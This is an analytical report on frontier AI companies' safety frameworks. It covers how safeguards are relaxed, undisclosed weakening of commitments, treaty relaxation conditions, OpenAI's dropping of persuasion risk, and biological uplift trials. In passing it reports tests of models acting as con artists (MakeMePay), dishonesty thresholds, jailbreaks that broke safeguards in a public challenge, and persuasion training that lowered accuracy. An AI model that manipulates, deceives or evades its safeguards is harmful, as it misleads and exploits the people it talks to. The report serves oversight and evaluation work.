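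Anthropic is much more precise about when extra safeguards become necessary. A model crosses one of its thresholds, for automating AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress ran at double both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations, plausibly because of automation. The definition does not cover progress that doubles one year and slows the next, so it is unclear whether the extra safeguards would then lapse.

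An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, set out more clearly how a model could qualify for lighter protection. Anthropic could deploy a model under the lower ASL-2 standard if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that might be near a threshold did not qualify, so Anthropic had to justify using the lighter standard. The evidence had to concern what the model could do, so a year without incidents would not have been enough.

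Some of the most explicit rules for lowering safeguards depend on what competitors do. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

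The argument for such a clause is that a safeguard prevents little harm if anyone it stops can switch to a rival without one. Anthropic similarly argues that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

The argument against these clauses is that every company can reason this way. Suppose one developer drops a filter, and a second loosens its own because the added risk is now small. A third can then cite both to justify doing the same. Each step adds little to the existing risk, but together the steps may add a lot. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this process but doesn't stop it, because the rival can loosen its safeguards again. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI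 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, object that clauses like these tie standards to what the industry does rather than to the absolute level of risk.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, has a related rule that applies if the company has a significant lead in developing highly capable AI. Anthropic will then delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may also end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A competitor's progress can therefore lift the requirement even if the risk has not fallen.

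OpenAI's clause may change, because the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI described a stricter procedure. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to widen access to a model. OpenAI is less definite about who checks the decision, writing only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review it and a board committee may oversee it.

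*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post critiquing the 2025 version, points out that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard is sufficient. Where no such level is set, outsiders cannot tell whether a lighter safeguard still meets the standard.

### What the frameworks promise about monitoring

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best commitments of all twelve would score 54%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may monitor more than it has promised to.

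Most of the companies had made few commitments that would prevent them from reducing their monitoring. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or lower on how often they would test their models. Anthropic scored highest, with 100%, followed by Naver, a South Korean internet company, with 90%. Naver aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. Anthropic's schedule also combined a time limit with a trigger based on how much more powerful the model had become, which brings testing forward when a model improves quickly.

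The companies promised even less about checking that safeguards still work. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on this, at 43% each, and six companies scored 10% or lower. None set a proper numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Without a target, there is no agreed level at which a safeguard counts as having failed, and no baseline for judging a later claim that it works as well as before.

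Ten of the twelve also scored 10% or lower on tracking changes outside the model, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways to draw out a model's abilities. These changes can raise the risk while test scores stay the same.

Stelling and colleagues found one commitment close to what is needed to claim that a risk is stable. For models under ASL-3 protection, Anthropic had to specify in advance which evidence would show that a system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and to review the system at reasonable intervals. Google DeepMind wrote only that it may update its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) if monitoring after release makes this necessary.

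### Rewriting the rule instead of meeting it

A company that wants to drop a requirement can also rewrite its framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often companies disclose such changes. He collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. He counted each promise separately and traced 710 of them.

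A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was (for example, by replacing "will" with "may"), what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

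The reader would not have learned this for 64% of the 392 material changes in the eight pairs for which the company published an account. In about half of these cases, the account indicated the kind of commitment that had changed. The accounts did not mention the other half, which made up 30% of all 392 changes. Zhu excluded xAI's four revisions from these percentages because xAI published no account of any of them.

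Some of the changes concern the thresholds and checks on which a later decision to reduce monitoring would depend:

| Company and date of new version | Earlier rule | Later rule | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to give outside researchers and governments access for testing | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Nothing about this change |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One threshold: AI speeds up AI progress substantially, e.g. to twice the 2020–2024 rate | AI speeds it up substantially compared with "historical rates" | That it had "sharpened" its definitions |
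| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | That it was "adjusting" the schedule |
| Meta, April 2026 | Do not release a model with high risk | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | The change and its direction |
| xAI, June 2026 | Deploy only if the model is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | A general judgement that the risks are acceptable | Nothing |

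Losing a numeric limit matters most for claims that a risk is stable, because an equivalence test needs a number and cannot be run against a word like "acceptable". xAI's numeric limit was lenient, but anyone with the test results could check whether a model was dishonest less than half the time.

In 2026, Anthropic and Naver replaced the testing schedules that had earned them high marks from Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic switched to Risk Reports every three to six months, which may be just as frequent. But it dropped the rule that a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better algorithms, would trigger a full assessment. It announced the new schedule but not the removal of this rule. Naver replaced its quarterly target and its trigger of a sixfold increase in performance with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards, and it announced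 that it was replacing the performance trigger.

In 2025 OpenAI also added an exemption that it left out of its twelve-item changelog. If a model is below the company's High threshold, compressed or further-trained versions of it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This saves work on minor variants, but it assumes that further training adds little capability.

Of the 306 existing commitments that companies changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments, including 57 in one revision by Meta. If these additions are counted, the share falls to just under half of all material changes.

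Companies were also less open about weakening their commitments. They failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap was in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time if each pair were equally likely to go either way. It nearly disappears if we count only the changes that companies did not mention at all, which were 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. Companies seem to have been vaguer about weakenings, but not much more likely to omit them. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, because changelog writers may just be more eager to describe new measures.

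The figures depend on how the coders separated clear announcements from vague ones. Zhu was the only human coder, and he used Claude models for the first pass and the checks. When he re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that companies had left out entirely fell from 53% to 30%. The broader figure fell only from 67% to 64% and is more reliable. Counting by document section instead of by individual commitment reduces it to 49%, because one announced change then makes the whole section count as announced.

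A *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked, avoids most of the problem. Zhu traced one Anthropic revision that came with a redline and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's written summaries left two unannounced or unclear. Anthropic published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026, which had 86 material changes.

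California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a materially modified framework within 30 days, with a justification. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, record how and why they changed them in a changelog, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Neither requires a redline, which would mark every change to the text, so a company can comply by explaining the general purpose of a revision. Zhu proposes also requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework.

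A list would help outsiders interpret later results, though it would not prevent a company from weakening a commitment. If a developer loosens a threshold and then reports that no model crossed it, outsiders need to know about the new threshold before they can treat the result as a sign of stability.

### Conditions for relaxing a treaty

Under a treaty limiting AI, governments that distrust one another would face the same questions, rather than a single company or regulator. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used to train an AI system. A *relaxation condition* is a condition for raising the cap, and a *termination condition* is a condition for ending the treaty.

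Finke looked for precedents in agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None of them specifies criteria for voiding the whole treaty, such as the danger having passed. They mainly set out how a single country can leave before the goal is met. Several of the arms treaties allow this after "extraordinary events" that threaten the country's supreme interests.

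Countries have used these exits, often with contentious results. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that it obstructed defences against terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members do not recognise it. The United States has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice. Finke therefore had little precedent for a rule under which countries agree that a danger has been dealt with.

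He judges possible conditions by four standards:

- **Accuracy.** The condition should be met only if the risks of advanced AI have really been addressed, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to block it.
- **Verifiability.** All the signatories should be able to tell whether the condition has been met, from evidence they trust.
- **Preservation of sovereignty.** A country should keep a plausible way out if its own view of the risks changes.
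- **Precedent.** Countries will have more confidence in a condition that has worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they were less worried, they would probably give more weight to keeping their freedom of action. His grades for seven approaches are:

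| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
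| Conditions specified later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

The incident condition comes closest to a claim that the risk is stable, but Finke's "medium" rating for its accuracy seems too high. He calls an absence of incidents only weak evidence, because a good record under the cap does not show that development without the cap would be safe. A state or company that wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents deliberately. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, so a requirement of zero incidents might never be met. Governments would have to agree on a tolerable number or severity, which would make the condition harder to verify than Finke's rating of "high" implies.

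"Progress in preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It scores best on accuracy because it addresses the danger directly, but it is harder to judge. Governments could ask a council of experts whether the risk had fallen enough, but they might not accept the council's answer. They could also set a technical test, such as requiring a capable model that testers cannot provoke into harmful output.

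An experiment described by Finke shows how easily such a test could mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to break a model's safeguards, but none obtained harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result would have raised the cap because of a safeguard that failed once more people attacked it.

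Because nobody can yet write a reliable condition for relaxing a cap, Finke recommends a five-year cap while a new international organisation works out the conditions. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The conditions would then need the signatories' approval, so the organisation could not impose a standard that some of them considered too lax or too strict.

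A country could still leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty started to build one. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI.

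If the signatories cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they may agree to extend the treaty by two years or let it end. An extension needs agreement, so a deadlock would lift the cap even if most governments thought the risk was still rising. A country that wanted the cap gone could end it by rejecting every proposed condition. Keeping the cap until the signatories accepted a condition would put the burden of proof on those who want to relax it, but some countries might then refuse to sign. Finke suggests reducing the risk of deadlock by letting an agreed subset of the signatories approve the next phase.

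## OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its tracked risks, 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI published scores for how persuasively its models write, and the newest models all scored about the same. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but the reason it gave was the scope of its framework, not the levelling off of the scores. Anyone claiming in 2025 that AI persuasion was stable would probably have cited these scores, which would not have supported the claim.

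### How OpenAI scored persuasive writing

ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit with about 4 million members. A member posts an opinion with reasons for it, and others reply with arguments against it. If a reply changes the member's view, the member awards its author a "delta".

OpenAI collected existing posts from the forum, along with persuasive replies that people had written, and had its models write replies to the same posts. Human evaluators then read a post with a single reply, written by either a person or a model, and rated how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. From about 3,000 ratings, OpenAI calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model reply was rated higher than a randomly chosen human one, which it called the model's percentile. A score of 50% means that the model's replies were about as persuasive as the human ones. OpenAI defined "clear superhuman performance" as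 a score above 95%.

OpenAI published the results in system cards, the documents in which it describes its safety tests of a new model. The *o1 system card* from September 2024 gives a score of 50.2% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. In December, OpenAI (2024) published a second card for the finished version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In January 2025, it added results for the smaller o3-mini.

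| System card | Models scored on ChangeMyView | OpenAI's summary of its newer models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-3.5 (50.2%), o1-mini (69.5%), GPT-4o (78.1%), o1-preview (81.8%) | About 70–80% |
| December 2024 | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview, o1 | About 80–90% |
| January 2025 | GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini | About 80–90% |

These scores don't form a consistent series. Ars Technica's article *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* put GPT-3.5 at the 38th percentile and o1-mini at the 77th, while OpenAI's September figures were about 50% and 69%. OpenAI warned in December that its results might differ slightly from earlier ones because it had switched to a newer GPT-4o and to the final version of o1-preview. Those switches don't explain why the score for GPT-3.5, a much older model, fell 12 points while o1-mini's rose about 8. The evaluators or the human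 replies may have changed too.

The move from the 70–80% band to the 80–90% band may therefore be partly due to a change in the test. The December and January scores are the most likely to be comparable, and they are less than two months apart.

The Ars Technica headline is also wrong about what the percentile measures. The score compares replies, not people, and OpenAI chose human replies that it describes as persuasive, so a typical Reddit user might do worse than this baseline. The evaluators graded how persuasive a reply seemed to them and did not report whether it had changed their minds.

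### Why the score could level off while models improved

A percentage cannot exceed 100, so a gain of a few points near the top takes a bigger improvement than the same gain in the middle. One way to correct for this is to convert the score, written as a fraction *p*, into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), and take the natural logarithm. Chess ratings work similarly, with equal gains in a player's strength adding equal amounts to the log-odds of winning.

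| Change in score | Change in odds | Change in log-odds | Same step starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 62% | 1.0 to 1.6 | 0.49 | 62% |
| 82% to 88% | 4.6 to 7.3 | 0.48 | 62% |
| 80% to 90% | 4.0 to 9.0 | 0.81 | 69% |
| 90% to 95% | 9.0 to 19.0 | 0.75 | 68% |

In log-odds, the step from 82% to 88% is about the same size as the step from 50% to 62%, although it is half as big in percentage points. A model could improve from the bottom of OpenAI's 80–90% band to the top, a gain about as large as going from 50% to 69%, and OpenAI's description of it would not change.

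This conversion assumes that replies compete as chess players do. If we assume instead that persuasive strength follows a bell curve, the step from 82% to 88% corresponds to one from 50% to about 60%. Neither calculation shows that OpenAI's models became more persuasive over these months, and the results are compatible with no improvement. But an equivalence test on the scores would need a much narrower margin near the top of the scale than in the middle, or a margin set in odds.

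The rating scale may also have made the 95% mark impossible to reach. Suppose that 20% of the human replies received the top rating of 5. A model that got a 5 on every reply would beat 80% of the human replies and tie with the other 20%. If each tie counts as half a win, its score would be 90%, the highest possible. OpenAI did not report how it counted ties or how many human replies got a 5, so outsiders can't tell how much higher its models could have scored.

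Even without this limit, comparing models with a fixed set of human replies becomes less informative as the models improve. A chess player who beats nearly everyone at her local club can get much better without much change in her results there. OpenAI could have compared its models with stronger competition, such as professional speechwriters or the best replies on the forum. The scores would then have started lower and had more room to rise.

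Small samples also make the scores hard to compare. The September card covers six versions of OpenAI's models, counting o1-mini and o1-preview separately before and after safety training. If OpenAI split 3,000 ratings evenly among these six and the human replies, each group had about 430. A score near 80% would then have a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points, or wider if the same evaluators rated many replies. The gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview was only 3.7 points.

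OpenAI cautions that its test results are probably lower bounds on what a model can do, since better prompts or added software could raise them. Flat results are weak evidence that the ability has stayed flat, because the testers may just have kept using the same method.

### Other persuasion tests from the same months

OpenAI ran other persuasion tests alongside ChangeMyView, and scores did not stay flat on all of them. In MakeMePay, a model playing a con artist tries to get money from a second model, which has $100. OpenAI used GPT-4o as the victim and ran 1,000 conversations for each model playing the con artist. In December, o1 obtained a payment in about 24% of conversations before safety training and 27% after it. In January, o3-mini obtained one in 79% before safety training, although OpenAI placed both models in the same ChangeMyView band.

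The jump could mean that o3-mini was better at manipulation, or only that it had found a trick that works on GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show that people would be three times as likely to pay. The sums were also small, at just 9% of the available money. The result does show that whether persuasion looks flat depends on the choice of test, since a company that reported only ChangeMyView would have had no change to discuss.

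A third test gave contradictory results. Evaluators compared short political messages from two models and picked the more persuasive one. In September, o1-preview beat GPT-4o, winning 54% of the comparisons. By December, a newer GPT-4o beat o1-preview, o1-mini and the version of o1 without safety training. In January, OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o, winning 53%.

OpenAI noted that data on user preferences had more influence on the newer GPT-4o. If that is why it did better, an update to an existing model can make it more persuasive, and a developer that tests only new models could miss the change.

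Anthropic had found a clearer trend across three generations of its Claude models. Among both small and large models, evaluators rated each generation as more persuasive than the one before. Arguments by the most capable model, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from human ones. Without an equivalence margin, this result doesn't show that the two were equally persuasive. The trend across generations also gave little reason to expect that later models would stop at the human level.

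### The decision and the reason OpenAI gave

OpenAI left out the ChangeMyView test before it changed its framework. Its February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5 listed only two persuasion tests, MakeMePay and a game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a code word. OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion also depends on how people personalise content, distribute it at scale and present it over time. The influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a test of single replies to Reddit posts cannot capture.

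This was a good argument for building a better test. About seven weeks later, OpenAI took persuasion out of the framework altogether.

Under the old framework, a persuasion rating could block a release. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and could deploy only models rated medium or below after safeguards, according to its *Deep research System Card* (2025). OpenAI rated o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion, one level below a rating that would have stopped deployment. A critical rating meant persuasiveness "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act against their natural interest, as Ars Technica quoted the definition.

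In detail, the new framework's five criteria for a Tracked Category, all of which a risk must meet, are:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path by which advanced AI would lead to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** A plausible scenario ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
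4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools available in about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure can put it right.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria for tracked risks because the framework specifically covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems of AI persuasion need societal solutions. Because OpenAI justified the removal by scope and severity rather than by a plateau in the scores, it did not need evidence that the risk was stable.

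OpenAI did not specify which of the five criteria persuasion fails. The most likely one is severity, since OpenAI referred to its definition. Propaganda can contribute to a war or a massacre, but tracing thousands of deaths to one model's arguments would be very hard.

Persuasion might also fail on measurability, given OpenAI's doubts in February, but that alone would not explain why OpenAI dropped it entirely. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its Research Categories partly because it cannot study them fully without classified information. It could have put persuasion there too if measurement had been the only difficulty.

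The other two criteria are open to argument. Governments spread propaganda long before 2021, but an outcome also counts as new if existing tools could not have achieved it at the same scale or cost. A campaign that argues individually with millions of voters might qualify. Whether the harm is irremediable depends on the case, because a government can correct a false rumour more easily than it can rerun an election.

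The framework still includes some persuasion as part of other dangers. Its Research Category for long-range autonomy covers models that could carry out a cyberattack or similar operation without human direction, including any social engineering (deceiving people to gain access or information) that the operation requires. OpenAI therefore still has a reason to study whether a model can manipulate an employee into revealing a password, though it no longer tracks whether a model can sway a voter.

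For everything else, OpenAI relies on other measures. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Its usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying, and its staff investigate misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI also promised to keep studying its models' persuasive and relational capabilities. It supports an industry group working on labelling AI content, and proposed laws on the subject in Florida and California.

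These measures can reduce harm, but they do not replace a test before release. Investigators find operations only after someone has started using the model, and they see only those that leave recognisable traces on OpenAI's systems. A count of detected operations could stay flat because manipulation is rare or because manipulators are hard to spot. The promise to study persuasion is closer to the old arrangement, but it includes no fixed schedule or capability threshold.

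### The case against the decision and the case for it

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions for Fortune the day after the announcement. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. Courtney Radsch, senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that the change ignored context, since persuasion can endanger children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments.

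Etzioni's objection concerns the trend in persuasion, which the published scores neither confirm nor rule out. If he was right, the trend would be a reason to keep measuring persuasion even if the harm so far was small. Radsch's objection would hold even if persuasion had stopped improving. A chatbot that manipulates one child into self-harm does terrible damage but falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so she is in effect disputing the decision to reserve the framework for disasters. OpenAI answers that its other safety work covers many less severe harms, so removing a risk from the framework does not mean ignoring it.

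Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about moving goalposts, and said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave certain risks a lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be "inching up" on them. Once OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework, no persuasion score could block a release. OpenAI could have answered this objection more easily than any other, by publishing a final set of results and stating that no model in development was near the high level. Without that evidence, outsiders had to trust that OpenAI was not removing an obstacle to a release.

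An AI safety researcher who did not work for OpenAI defended the decision, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn. He thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation and malicious persuasion through terms of service. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and that it is a vaguer and more ambivalent danger than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A persuasive chatbot can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

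His argument is strongest on the limits of testing. The same skill that lets a model talk someone out of a conspiracy theory would let it talk someone into one, so a high score doesn't show whether the model will do harm. Watching how people use it might be more informative. But skill in biology or computer security can also be used for good, such as helping to develop a vaccine or fix a vulnerability, and OpenAI continued to track both. Tests before release and investigations afterwards also provide different information, and a company can do both.

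The EU was also reconsidering such tests. Some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft code of practice for the AI Act had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. Krishna, the RAND Europe researcher, called AI's persuasive power in politics "still a contested issue".

### What researchers found in conversations with people

Researchers have since measured persuasion in ways that avoid several of the problems with ChangeMyView. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants held short debates with either a person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent had information about the participant's background. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive.

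The researchers measured how far participants agreed with a position after the debate, which is closer to actual persuasion than a rating of someone else's argument. The score lies near the middle of the scale, so later models have plenty of room to score higher. GPT-4 is older than GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, so the result does not establish a trend, but it does show that a test based on real conversations was feasible.

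*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and human experts. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 462* (2026), the AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win cash bonuses of £1,000. In a separate comparison, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

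The donations are much stronger evidence than a rating from 1 to 5, because people gave up their own money. The comparison with experts is compatible with OpenAI's earlier conclusion that its models did not outperform top human writers, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested live conversation and included newer models. But GPT-4o, which OpenAI had scored on ChangeMyView in 2024, was on Clark's list of the strongest persuaders, behind two Claude models. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but he was reporting the preprint's ranking.

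After coaching, the experts could match the AI when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. According to the preprint, the AI's advantage came from supplying more information more quickly. A test in which evaluators read one finished reply doesn't measure speed and gives the model little opportunity to answer objections. The ChangeMyView score could therefore have stayed flat while models became much more persuasive in conversation.

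The same group had earlier studied what makes a model persuasive, in experiments with 76,977 participants and more than 91,000 conversations about politics. The models differed in scale by a factor of more than 10,000, and the most advanced included GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers also compared eight prompting strategies and three methods of further training. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and prompting increased it by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual.

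These results weaken any claim of stability based on scores for successive models. Even if standard models had not become more persuasive for a year, a campaign could train one to persuade and get a much stronger effect. OpenAI's framework accounts for this kind of risk in the categories it still tracks by requiring tests that approximate the most an adversary could get out of a model. A persuasion test that met the same standard would have to include versions that the testers had trained and prompted to persuade.

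The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims that the models made. Methods that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. A company that measures only persuasiveness would miss this loss of accuracy. The finding also matters for the argument that persuasion can do good, since a model that wins people over with false claims is a worse tool for correcting conspiracy theories.

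OpenAI may still have been right about severity. Raising money for a charity is not catastrophic harm, and an opinion changed in an experiment may not last or affect a vote. But the experiments undermine two other possible arguments for ending the tests, that persuasion had stopped improving and that nobody could measure it in a realistic setting. OpenAI had not made the first argument, and in February 2025 it had presented the difficulty of measurement as a reason to look for a better method.

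In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The definition includes the severity that OpenAI found lacking. Ordinary persuasive writing would not qualify, but the threshold gives the company a reason to keep checking whether its models are nearing the point where persuasion becomes dangerous on a large scale.

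The threshold is still hard to apply because "substantially" and "high-stakes" leave a lot to judgement, and a company could interpret them so strictly that no model ever qualified. OpenAI's framework allows it to track persuasion again, since it reviews its Tracked Categories periodically and when it learns significant new information. But OpenAI named no experimental result, such as an AI outperforming expert persuaders, that would oblige it to do so.

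## Biological uplift trials that found no significant effect

OpenAI kept biology among its tracked risks when it dropped persuasion. Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to track this risk by counting them. The Global Terrorism Database lists 36 in 50 years, out of about 210,000 attacks of all kinds (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Researchers therefore measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. They give some people an AI system and the internet, give others only the internet, and compare the results.

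Two studies from early 2024 and a larger trial from 2026 found no significant difference on their main measures. Someone might cite all three to argue that developers can worry less about biological risk, so it matters how much uplift each could have missed.

### Two studies of written answers

Mouton and colleagues at the research institute RAND asked teams to role-play as attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. The main comparison involved 12 teams of three people. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security then scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

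Plans for a biological attack scored an average of 3.30 when written with a model and 3.52 when written without one (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help plan such an attack.

Twelve teams are too few to support such a firm conclusion. Their scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having a model, so the models may have made the plans worse or raised their scores by almost a quarter. The trial would have needed about 50 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point.

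A team's members seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams, all with access to a model. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and they scored lowest and third-lowest of all 15. The other team, whose members were skilled at getting around models' restrictions, scored highest, but mainly by reading published research. Its plan also didn't go through the panel discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

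One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. That model's result therefore applies to the model with its safeguards, and is weak evidence of what it could do without them. Mouton and colleagues did not measure how far the models were from being useful, and they recommended monitoring later ones.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, all working alone. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Each person had up to five hours for five written tasks, and graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers.

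On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' by 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was significant and summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift". "At most" implies an upper limit, which a non-significant result does not provide. OpenAI also listed as a limitation that the study could detect only very large effects.

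### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI's conclusion depended on a *Bonferroni correction*. When researchers run many tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, some will probably come out significant by luck. The correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups of people, which makes 50 tests. If it corrected for all of them, a result needed a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant. A test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 threshold would detect the same effect only about a quarter of the time at 0.001.

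The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction, because it suits a search through many unrelated comparisons and this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described this as the core objection to the study.

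Marcus is right about the choice of test. OpenAI wrote that missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, and the Bonferroni correction makes false alarms less likely but misses more likely. A single test of total accuracy, planned in advance, would have suited the purpose better. The footnote is still weaker evidence of uplift than that planned test would have been, because it describes one analysis that OpenAI chose after seeing the data.

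Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker than he claims. He compares the GPT-4 group doing better on all five tasks to five coins all landing heads, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include stronger biologists, it would probably have done better on every task. On one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 scored at least 8, OpenAI's threshold for concern, against one of the 25 without it. Marcus reads this as a fourfold increase, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time.

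Marcus adds that nobody can prove a null hypothesis, which is true of the claim that GPT-4 has exactly no effect. An equivalence test could still show that the uplift is smaller than a chosen margin, but neither study set one. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Someone who can write a good answer about laboratory work may not be able to do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, partly funded it.

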